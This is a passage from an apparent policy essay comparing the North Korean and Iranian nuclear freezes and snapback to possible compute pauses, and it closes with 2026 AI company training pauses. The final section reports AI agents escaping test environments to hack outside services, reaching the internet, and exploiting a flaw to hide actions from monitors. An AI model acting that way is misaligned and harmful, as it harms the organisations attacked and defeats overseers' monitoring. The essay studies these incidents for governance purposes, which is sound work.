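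North Korea then destroyed evidence that inspectors needed to check whether the fuel in its small reactor was the first load, as it claimed. If the fuel was a replacement, North Korea could have taken plutonium from an earlier load. In May 1994 it unloaded the fuel so hastily that inspectors could not reconstruct the reactor's history, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). On 10 June the IAEA's Board declared that North Korea was widening its noncompliance and cut off non-medical technical assistance to the country. North Korea left the IAEA three days later.

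A visit that month by former US president Jimmy Carter eased the crisis. The United States and North Korea then negotiated the Agreed Framework and signed it on 21 October 1994. North Korea promised to freeze five facilities and eventually dismantle its reactors. The plutonium figures come from *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (Nikitin, 2013), a report for the US Congress.

| Frozen facility | State in 1994 | Possible plutonium output |
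|---|---|---|
| 5-megawatt reactor, Yongbyon | In use since 1986 | About 6 kg a year |
| 50-megawatt reactor, Yongbyon | Partly built | About 275 kg a year together with the Taechon reactor, by a CIA estimate |
| 200-megawatt reactor, Taechon | Partly built | Included in the 275 kg |
| Reprocessing plant, Yongbyon | Tested in 1990 | Separates plutonium from used fuel |
| Fuel fabrication plant, Yongbyon | Built | Makes fuel rods for the reactors |

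The roughly 8,000 fuel rods from the small reactor stayed in North Korea, in sealed containers that the IAEA monitored. Nikitin estimates that they held 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for four to six weapons.

In return, the United States agreed to organise an international consortium that would supply two light-water reactors, with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, by 2003. To replace the energy it gave up, North Korea would also receive 150,000 tons of heavy fuel oil by October 1995, then 500,000 tons a year until the first reactor was ready. The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists these terms along with an American assurance that the United States would not threaten or use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

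GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cited an estimate that 500,000 tons of oil covered 45 per cent of North Korea's heavy fuel oil needs in 1996. By July 1999 the oil deliveries had cost $222 million. American energy assistance under the agreement eventually passed $400 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005).

The agreement postponed the inspection that had started the crisis. North Korea did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until the first reactor's key nuclear components were due for delivery. By 2002, the consortium expected to deliver them in mid-2005. The IAEA had calculated that it would need three to four years to verify North Korea's original declaration, so it had to start by mid-2002 to keep to that schedule. But 17 rounds of technical talks produced no progress on the main issues, and North Korea refused to discuss a programme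 of work.

The UN Security Council nevertheless noted the agreement "with satisfaction" in November 1994 and asked the IAEA to monitor the freeze. In doing so, it accepted a delay in the compliance it had demanded 18 months earlier. Unlike in Iran's first suspension, the 1993 finding stayed on record throughout, but it gave the agency no practical way into the two waste sites.

### What the freeze stopped and what it missed

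Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon continuously from 1994 to the end of 2002, and North Korea is not known to have separated any plutonium there in those years. Nikitin estimates that it had separated no more than 10 kilograms before 1994. At 6 kilograms a year, the small reactor could have made another 48 kilograms during the freeze. Together with the plutonium in the sealed rods, that would have been enough for about a dozen weapons at 6 kilograms each.

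The larger reactors were years from completion in 1994, so nobody can say how much plutonium the freeze prevented them from making. But North Korea never finished them, even after the agreement collapsed. Stopping their construction was probably the freeze's most lasting achievement. The CIA estimated that the reactors would have produced 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, which is enough for more than 40 weapons.

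All five frozen facilities belonged to the plutonium route. The agreement covered enrichment only indirectly, through a promise to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration in which the two Koreas had renounced enrichment plants. North Korea's safeguards agreement also required it to declare any nuclear material it enriched. Enrichment for weapons was therefore forbidden, but the inspectors at Yongbyon monitored only the frozen facilities. The IAEA described this monitoring as a subset of what the safeguards agreement required.

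Enrichment was also harder to detect. Commercial satellites confirmed activity at the small reactor within weeks of its restart in 2003, and visitors could see steam rising from its cooling tower. Centrifuges have no such tower and can run in an ordinary-looking building.

Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani weapons scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad, had given North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges and training in their use. The CIA reported that North Korea began seeking centrifuge materials in large quantities in 2001. In 2002 the agency estimated that a plant under construction could supply material for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade.

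That estimate may have been too confident about the timing. In February 2007 Joseph DeTrani, the senior American intelligence official for North Korea, told a Senate committee that the agencies had high confidence in the evidence of purchases but only moderate confidence that the programme still existed. North Korea denied having such a programme until 2009. In November 2010 it showed an enrichment plant at Yongbyon to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who estimated that it had 2,000 centrifuges. Nikitin reports that North Korea could have altered the plant to produce 40 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. The IAEA assumes that one weapon requires 25 kilograms. Many analysts had known of the effort but were surprised by the plant's size and sophistication.

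### The collapse of the agreement

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted, in talks with the American envoy James Kelly, to having an enrichment programme for weapons. North Korea publicly denied it. The American government considered the programme a material breach, and in November the consortium decided to stop the oil shipments, starting with December's.

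On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it would lift the freeze because oil shipments had stopped. Ten days later it began cutting seals and disabling cameras, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors to leave. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. The Board reported the case to the Security Council again on 12 February, by 31 votes to none with Russia and Cuba abstaining, according to Aita (2003). The 1993 finding made this second report simple, since the Board needed only to declare "further noncompliance", but the report did not stop North Korea's nuclear work.

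North Korea said it reprocessed all 8,000 fuel rods between January and June 2003. If that is true, it went from sealed fuel to enough plutonium for several weapons in about six months. Breakout time is the time a party needs to reach the forbidden result after abandoning its limits. The freeze had done little to lengthen it because the rods and the reprocessing plant remained in North Korea. Shipping the rods abroad would have removed this quick source of plutonium.

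North Korea also restarted the small reactor, and announced in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons. It tested one on 9 October 2006. A 2007 American intelligence report estimated that North Korea could have produced up to 50 kilograms of plutonium before the test, compared with the 10 kilograms or less it had separated before the freeze.

### Did the freeze work, or did it pay for delay?

People who dealt directly with North Korea have defended the agreement. Hecker, in a book that the Arms Control Association's *Hinge Points* reviews, argues that North Korea always pursued weapons but kept open the option of trading them away. He regards October 2002 as the first of at least six occasions when different choices could have led to a much better outcome, and faults the American government for abandoning the agreement instead of using it to settle the enrichment dispute. Joel Wit, who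 coordinated the agreement's implementation for the United States, also believes the Americans did not have to abandon it, according to a critical review of his book *Fallout* in The Washington Times (2026).

The critics argue that North Korea was rewarded for a promise it did not keep. Another article in The Washington Times (June 2026) says the 1994 agreement came from a cycle in which North Korea made threats, extracted concessions and then negotiated. A history of the first crisis, in an extract from the Center for American Progress, calls the secret programme "utterly incompatible" with the agreement. *North Korea's Place on the Chessboard* (2026), Sino-NK's review of *Fallout*, argues that Wit makes North Korea look like a more reliable partner than it was, and that American conduct alone cannot explain the collapse.

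The critics are right that North Korea started on another route during the freeze and never allowed the inspection it had refused in 1993. It still collected the oil. But North Korea also had a grievance, because the reactors promised for 2003 were far behind schedule. Builders poured the first concrete for one of them only in August 2002, and observers that year expected completion well after 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). The delay does not excuse a secret enrichment programme, but it meant North Korea had not yet received the largest benefit it was promised.

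The first bomb is better evidence for the freeze's defenders. Estimates of North Korea's stockpile assume that the 2006 test used 5 to 6 kilograms of plutonium, so the bomb appears to have come from the route that the freeze had closed, and was tested after the freeze ended. The enrichment effort had not yet produced a known bomb. When the United States and its partners stopped the oil in response to the hidden enrichment programme, they lost control of the plutonium, which was the more immediate danger. Continuing to deliver oil would have rewarded a violation, but they might have reduced the deliveries, or tied them to inspections of enrichment, before cutting them off. We don't know whether North Korea would have accepted either.

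After the test, six governments agreed in February 2007 on another shutdown at Yongbyon that again did not cover enrichment, although the United States had accused North Korea of it more than four years earlier. A deal in February 2012 did suspend enrichment, but only at Yongbyon, and American officials already thought it likely that North Korea had enrichment plants elsewhere. The deal collapsed within two months over a satellite launch.

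### The same gap in a training pause

A pause on large training runs would, like the freeze, restrict one route and leave others open. Inspectors could look for the large clusters such runs need, as they did for the reactors. But research on better algorithms could continue on far fewer chips, and could later allow a smaller run to produce a model as capable as one from a forbidden run. Developers can also improve models they already have.

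*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global "pause button" for training above a compute threshold, but accepts that better methods would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. It suggests that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, lowering it when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. But the panel could react only to models it knew about. A member could keep its best methods secret and stay below the threshold until it was ready to use them. If the pause covered only training runs, research into those methods would break no rule, unlike North Korea's work on centrifuges.

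## Iran, 2013 to 2026: a suspension with automatic return of sanctions

In July 2015, Iran reached a nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The deal limited both uranium enrichment and plutonium, while North Korea's 1994 freeze had covered only one route to a bomb. It also included snapback, a rule under which suspended UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began breaking its limits a year later. The UN sanctions returned in September 2025, three months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

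### The interim freeze of 2013

The Security Council's 2006 order did not stop Iran's enrichment. Iran installed thousands of centrifuges and enriched some uranium to 20 per cent. The Council tightened its sanctions in 2007, 2008 and 2010, and the United States and the European Union added their own. On 24 November 2013 Iran and the six powers agreed in Geneva on the Joint Plan of Action, which would freeze Iran's nuclear programme while they negotiated a lasting deal.

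The text published by OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, sets a six-month term, "renewable by mutual consent". Iran would not enrich uranium above 5 per cent. It would keep half of its 20 per cent enriched uranium as oxide, a solid used in reactor fuel, and dilute the rest to 5 per cent or less. It also agreed not to build a line to turn the oxide back into the gas that centrifuges need. The Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action* adds a pledge to make no further advances. In return, Iran got temporary relief from various economic sanctions, according to ASIL, the American Society of International Law.

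Iran's first suspension, in 2003, had no stated duration, and during its second suspension Iran finished converting 37 tonnes of yellowcake. The 2013 freeze moved Iran's most dangerous material further from a bomb while talks continued. The sanctions relief was also temporary, so the six powers could let it lapse if Iran stalled. The parties renewed the arrangement until the 2015 deal replaced it.

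### How the limits produced a breakout time of a year

The 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, is annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015). Its main provisions ran for different periods.

| Subject | Provision | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges at Natanz | No more than 5,060, all of the old IR-1 model | 10 |
| Advanced centrifuges | Tests of four models with uranium, without building up a stock | 10 |
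| Enrichment level | No more than 3.67 per cent | 15 |
| Enriched uranium | No more than 300 kg of UF6 gas, or the equivalent | 15 |
| Fordow, an underground plant | No uranium enrichment | 15 |
| Plutonium | No reprocessing of used fuel | 15 |
| Centrifuge rotors and bellows | IAEA surveillance | 20 |
| Uranium ore concentrate | IAEA monitoring at every plant that makes it | 25 |

The measures in the last two rows guarded against a secret enrichment plant, which would need both uranium and rotors. Inspectors in North Korea had monitored only the frozen sites, but in Iran they could follow the supplies that any hidden site would depend on.

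The UN, the European Union and the United States lifted the first set of sanctions in January 2016, after the IAEA verified that Iran had stored its excess centrifuges and taken the other agreed steps. A further set of EU sanctions was due to end after eight years, or sooner if the agency concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The deal still called Iran's nuclear limits "voluntary measures", but the Security Council's decisions on sanctions bound every UN member.

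The negotiators designed the limits around breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting the time to build it. At the UN Security Council's *7488th meeting* (2015), the American ambassador, Samantha Power, said the deal would lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to a year. Iran would give up two thirds of its centrifuges and 98 per cent of its enriched uranium, which had been enough for about ten weapons.

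The one-year breakout time can be roughly calculated. It is the number of separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment work, needed for one bomb, divided by the number the centrifuges perform in a year. An IR-1 centrifuge performs about 0.9 SWU a year. One bomb needs about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, which contains the IAEA's 25 kilograms of U-235. Making this from natural uranium takes about 5,400 SWU, but starting from uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent takes only about 1,500, because most of the work goes into the first few per cent.

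Before the deal, Iran had plenty of low-enriched uranium and was running about 10,000 of its roughly 18,000 centrifuges. The 300 kilograms of uranium gas the deal allowed would supply only about a quarter of the material for one bomb. Iran would have to make the rest from natural uranium, which raises the total enrichment work to about 4,400 separative work units (SWU).

| Centrifuges running | With a large stock of low-enriched uranium | With 300 kg |
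|---|---|---|
| 10,000 IR-1s | 2 months | 6 months |
| 5,060 IR-1s | 4 months | 12 months |

These figures leave out the time needed to rearrange the machines, but they are close to the official ones. They also show that Iran had to accept both limits, because halving the number of running centrifuges would have gained only about two months if Iran had kept its uranium.

### Snapback under resolution 2231

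A party that thought Iran was breaking the deal could restore the UN sanctions in five steps:

1. It takes the complaint to the Joint Commission, a body of all the parties, which has 15 days to settle it unless they agree on more. Other dispute stages can follow.
2. If it is still dissatisfied, it notifies the Security Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance". This starts a 30-day clock.
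3. Any Council member may propose a resolution to continue the relief. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
4. The Council votes on that resolution within the 30 days.
5. If the resolution fails, six earlier resolutions with their sanctions apply again after the thirtieth day. The relief continues if the complaining party reports before then that the problem has been resolved.

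New sanctions normally need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto, so Russia or China could have protected Iran. Under snapback, continuing the sanctions relief needed nine votes and no veto, so the United States, Britain or France could end it alone. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme brings attention*, report that some Council diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto". They add that the relief would also end if fewer than nine members voted to continue it, which gave the ten elected members a say.

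A compute agreement could also use snapback against a violator that holds a veto, since another permanent member could veto the resolution to continue the violator's relief from penalties. But snapback can only restore penalties that were approved earlier. Russia and China had voted for sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. For a compute agreement, the United States and China would have to approve penalties against themselves in advance.

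The penalty was also hard to use for a small breach. Snapback restored all six resolutions at once, and resolution 2231 recorded Iran's statement that it would treat their return as grounds to stop observing the deal. A government that found Iran slightly over a limit could protest, or it could use snapback and probably lose all the limits.

### The American withdrawal and Iran's response

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. The deal had no comparable penalty for an American withdrawal. Iran could complain to the Joint Commission, but snapback could restore only the sanctions on Iran itself. Iran's real remedy was in paragraph 26, where it had warned that it would treat renewed American sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments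 "in whole or in part".

Iran waited a year while the Europeans tried to preserve its trade, and then stopped performing some of its commitments. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its uranium stock and enrichment level. Later that year it dropped the limits on research and resumed enrichment at Fordow. In January 2020 it dropped the last operational restrictions, and in April 2021 it began enriching to 60 per cent. Iran presented the early steps as reversible if its economic benefits returned.

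France, Germany and Britain took the first step towards snapback on 14 January 2020, when they complained to the Joint Commission. Press reports said their real aim was to save the deal. The parties then extended the 15-day limit indefinitely.

The United States tried to start snapback sooner. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that resolution 2231 gave it a fixed right to do so, and that it had not lost this right by leaving a non-binding political arrangement. The Europeans replied that only a "participant State" could complain and that the United States was no longer one. Most Council members rejected the American claim, and the sanctions stayed lifted. A clause stating clearly what rights a party keeps after leaving would have prevented this dispute.

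Meanwhile Iran's engineers were learning to build and run advanced centrifuges. Iran could put centrifuges in storage and ship uranium abroad, but it could not give back this knowledge. The deal had deliberately slowed this learning by allowing tests of up to 30 IR-6 and IR-8 machines only after eight and a half years. From 2019 Iran ran advanced models in much larger numbers. If an IR-6 does five times the work of an IR-1, as common estimates suggest, about 1,000 of them match all the machines that the deal allowed at Natanz. Even if a new agreement had restored every limit of 2015, Iran would still have known how to fit the same capacity into a much smaller building.

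### The finding of June 2025 and the strikes

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in noncompliance because it had failed, in years of inquiries, to explain traces of uranium that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. The finding concerned Iran's safeguards agreement, not the limits of the 2015 deal, and Iran owed an explanation whether or not the deal survived. According to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*, Western officials suspect that the traces could point to a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003.

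Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The American and Iranian governments had been negotiating since April. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later said the attack "right in the middle of negotiations" gave Iran no reason to trust the Americans (United Nations, *UN / IRAN SANCTIONS VOTE*).

The vote can hardly have prompted the strikes, because one day is too short to plan such a campaign. But the strikes made the finding of little practical use, because inspectors could no longer check whether Iran was correcting the breach. The IAEA stopped its inspections as soon as the bombing started and withdrew its staff for safety at the end of June, according to an agency report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026). On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Rafael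 Grossi, the agency's director general, replied that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the attacks, and inspectors no longer know where all of it is. That amount is enough for ten weapons by the agency's yardstick, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Enriching enough of it for one bomb to 90 per cent takes only about 60 separative work units (SWU), which even the 5,060 old centrifuges allowed under the 2015 deal could in theory provide in less than a week.

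In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argued that the strikes held a lesson for AI treaties: a trusted inspectorate cannot settle such a conflict by itself. He wrote that hardly anyone doubted the inspectors' main conclusions about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling". He also thought it plausible that the 2015 deal would have prevented the crisis had it survived.

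### The deadline of October 2025

Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption. The Security Council would then drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda, and any new sanctions would need an ordinary vote, which Russia or China could veto. Snapback took 30 days, so the Europeans had to start it by mid-September. Iran had a reason to hold out until the resolution expired.

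France, Germany and Britain notified the Council on 28 August. They offered to postpone the sanctions by extending the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities, including the bombed ones.

On 19 September, the Council voted on a resolution to continue the relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution needed nine votes in favour to pass, so no veto was needed to defeat it.

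A week later Russia and China proposed extending resolution 2231 to 18 April 2026, and lost by the same count. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records the arguments. Russia said that Iran had made serious progress on the European conditions. France replied that Iran would not meet even "a minimal demand", to be open about the location of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. Slovenia wanted precise conditions attached to any extension. Sierra Leone objected that the text set no deadlines for restoring access or lowering enrichment. The extension would have given Iran six more months without requiring any specific action, and postponed the deadline that had brought Iran to Cairo.

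The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time (JURIST, *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, 2025). Russia denied this. Its representative had told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." A letter circulated by the United Nations (2025) argued that the process had to begin with the deal's own dispute procedure. Britain answered that the resolution required only a participant's notification. The text favours Britain on the Council's part of the process, since paragraph 11 mentions only the notification. The Europeans had also filed their complaint with the Joint Commission in 2020, but never concluded it.

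Iran still rejects the sanctions. A year later, in a note published by Mehr News Agency (2026), it pointed out that some permanent members of the Council had rejected the claim that the old resolutions were back in force. Reversing the veto stopped Russia and China from blocking the return of sanctions but could not make them apply the sanctions. A compute agreement that relied on cutting off a violator's chip supply would have the same weakness if a major chip producer disputed the penalty.

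### Inspections and war in 2026

On 20 November 2025, the IAEA Board called for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further attacks on nuclear sites.

In September 2026, 15 months after the finding, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Snapback was no longer available, so permanent members could veto any action the Council proposed in response. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the move "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). If the Board had reported Iran immediately after the finding, snapback would still have been available, although the Europeans did not need a report to use it.

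Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes Iran's foreign ministry as saying that the alleged noncompliance stems from the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks cannot explain the 2025 finding, which came before them, but the ministry's argument is stronger against the newer complaint that Iran does not let inspectors into the bombed sites. Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, said the country had not suspended its safeguards obligations but could not carry them out during military operations.

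In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency asked Iran for "incremental steps" towards the return of inspectors. It said it could not conclude that Iran's declared nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant, in September. They had never seen a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan and did not know its exact location. Iran answered that inspections would not resume until "the root causes of the present situation" had been addressed, as reported in JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. American and Iranian forces were still exchanging fire a few days later, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

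### Did the automatic penalty hold the suspension together?

Iran observed the main limits from January 2016 until mid-2019. At first it was receiving sanctions relief and risked snapback if it cheated, so it had two reasons to comply. The American withdrawal removed much of the relief but not the risk, since three European governments could still restore the UN sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then went on to exceed all of them. The threat of snapback was therefore not enough without the relief, probably because American sanctions were already doing much of the damage that UN sanctions could have done.

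The threat of sanctions returning may still have had some effect. Iran stopped at 60 per cent enrichment and never announced going to 90, but fear of an attack would explain that equally well.

Only the last part of the penalty was automatic, because a government first had to choose to complain to the Council. The Europeans put that off for more than five years after January 2020. They had good reason to wait, because using snapback would end what remained of the deal and leave them with no further threat. The IAEA Board had hesitated over Iran in 2003 for a similar reason. The expiry date eventually forced a decision. By then, Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60 per cent for several bombs, and inspectors had lost access to it.

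### What happened when the United States left first

China told the Security Council that the American withdrawal and the "maximum pressure" that followed had left Iran no choice but to scale back its compliance. France said that Iran had chosen to stop implementing its commitments and had escalated its programme. The first breaches fit China's account, since they came only after a year of renewed sanctions and Iran had warned of them in the deal itself. That account explains less well why Iran went as far as enriching uranium to 60 per cent, or why it failed to account for the uranium traces, a duty that did not depend on American sanctions relief.

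Several governments held the right to start snapback, so three of them could still use it seven years after the United States withdrew. But the bargain itself did not last, because the deal protected only one side against a broken promise. If Iran cheated, any of the other parties could bring the sanctions back. When the United States stopped providing sanctions relief, Iran's only recourse was to resume the work it had suspended.

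Resolution 2231 gave companies some protection by promising that restored UN sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts they had already signed with Iran. It did not protect them from sanctions that the United States restored on its own, which is what happened. A stronger bargain would have ensured that the United States also lost something by leaving, for example by placing some of Iran's benefits beyond the control of any one government.

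## The AI company pauses of 2026 and the first US-China talks

In the summer and autumn of 2026, two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, halted some of their training and testing after their models broke into other organisations' computers. No treaty body set the terms, so each company decided what to stop and when to restart. OpenAI's last and widest pause ended on 1 October. By then the American and Chinese governments had begun talks on AI, but these left out the chips that a compute agreement would limit.

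### What OpenAI stopped and what it continued

In July, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents had escaped from a test environment, and they also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward when it succeeds. In August, early tests suggested that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, could find unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems and exploit them without human guidance. In September, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused again.

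OpenAI described the first two halts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). It announced the end of the September pause on 23 October.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | What OpenAI did before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks after the July attack | RL on the latest models intended for release | Other research, and products for customers | Strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring |
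| Until 28 August | The largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and tests, and work on releasing Astra | Set new safety and security requirements for the run |
| About 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Attacks by teams of AI agents on the company's own defences | Repaired the flaws the agents found and barred internet access |

The public learned of the first pause on 18 August, apparently after the two weeks were over. Outsiders could hardly have checked it even during those weeks, because it applied to models "intended for deployment", which depends on a company's plans. OpenAI could have continued the same training on a model it called experimental. There is no evidence that it did, but an inspector could not have ruled it out by examining the chips.

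The chips may not have stood idle either. OpenAI promised to stop only one kind of training on one group of models, so it could give the same chips to other research or to customers. It trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip that includes the H100, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If each is only as fast as an H100 and reaches 40 per cent of its peak, that many chips perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two weeks, five times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. A compute agreement that accepted a pause limited to one kind of training on one group of models might not reduce compute use at all.

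OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large run. Pausing that run had not prevented the release, because the run was for future versions of Astra. Iran's first suspension had a similar gap, since Iran could finish its conversion plant while its centrifuges were stopped.

The pauses nonetheless delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its expanded monitoring also uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. These are the company's own statements, but a developer in a race has little reason to invent delays.

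### Who checked before the restart

OpenAI itself decided when to resume training after each pause. In tests during the September pause, teams of its agents tried to break out of their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet. The company said it had fixed the flaws and had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The tests were useful, but OpenAI wanted to resume training and also judged whether it had passed them.

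Reports differ on when this pause began. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the research model's escape to 2 September, while Press Trust of India dates it to 20 September. The later date fits the length of the pause, which lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it must have begun around 20 September.

OpenAI disclosed the restart 22 days after it happened. Until then, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in force. When Iran restarted uranium conversion at Isfahan in 2005, the IAEA was monitoring the site, so governments knew at once and could argue about a response. A treaty board that accepts a suspension needs to learn of a restart at least as quickly, and preferably in advance.

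Two nonprofit groups that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to examine the company's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them while they were on site and supplied their devices, which could not leave the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

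The researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI later told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the patches. They gave the company a 61-page report and published only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information.

METR and Redwood's review covered the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July. It did not establish whether OpenAI had kept to a pause, and it ended well before the September pause. Unlike the IAEA's inspectors, METR and Redwood reported to the company they were examining, and they had no power to delay a restart.

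### Anthropic's pause and the pledge it had dropped

Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. It withdrew that promise in February 2026 when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

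Anthropic nevertheless paused some work that summer. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Anthropic decided which environments counted as higher-risk, and the pause left it free to continue training in the rest.

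OpenAI's September pause covered evaluations too, which made sense because the tests themselves had let models reach other people's computers. But developers and outside experts use evaluations to learn what a model can do. In a treaty case, the board might want some tests of a suspect model to continue, and the suspension would have to permit them.

Both companies had their own reasons to stop. Their models had attacked outsiders, and more attacks would have brought more blame and possibly more regulation. A government accused of a forbidden training run may have less reason to pause. If it believes it can control the model, pausing would mainly mean losing time to its rivals. Anthropic's policy change concerned the same problem, which a company is unlikely to solve alone if it has no assurance about what its competitors will do.

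Many people in the industry want governments to provide that assurance. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems work on improving AI. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, called for doing this through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, ANI reported. Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the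 world", so he was unlikely to favour a slowdown that bound only American companies.

Companies have also feared that the evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. An international inspectorate would raise the same fear more strongly, because some of its inspectors might come from a rival country.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court, according to NDTV Profit. OpenAI signed during its September pause and restarted training two days later by its own decision.

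### An alert channel, but no talks on chips

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to launch a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said at the time that the two countries wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The United States proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

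Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and an incident channel at their Washington summit a few days later. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's Commerce Ministry counted the September talks as the first session and expected the next before the end of November, but the American administration described the November session as the first.

Bessent wants each government to warn the other quickly if one of its models is involved in a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said publicly who would run the warning channel or what should happen after a warning. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University saw an advantage in such a modest start because the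 two countries need only recognise that they share vulnerabilities, without trusting each other first.

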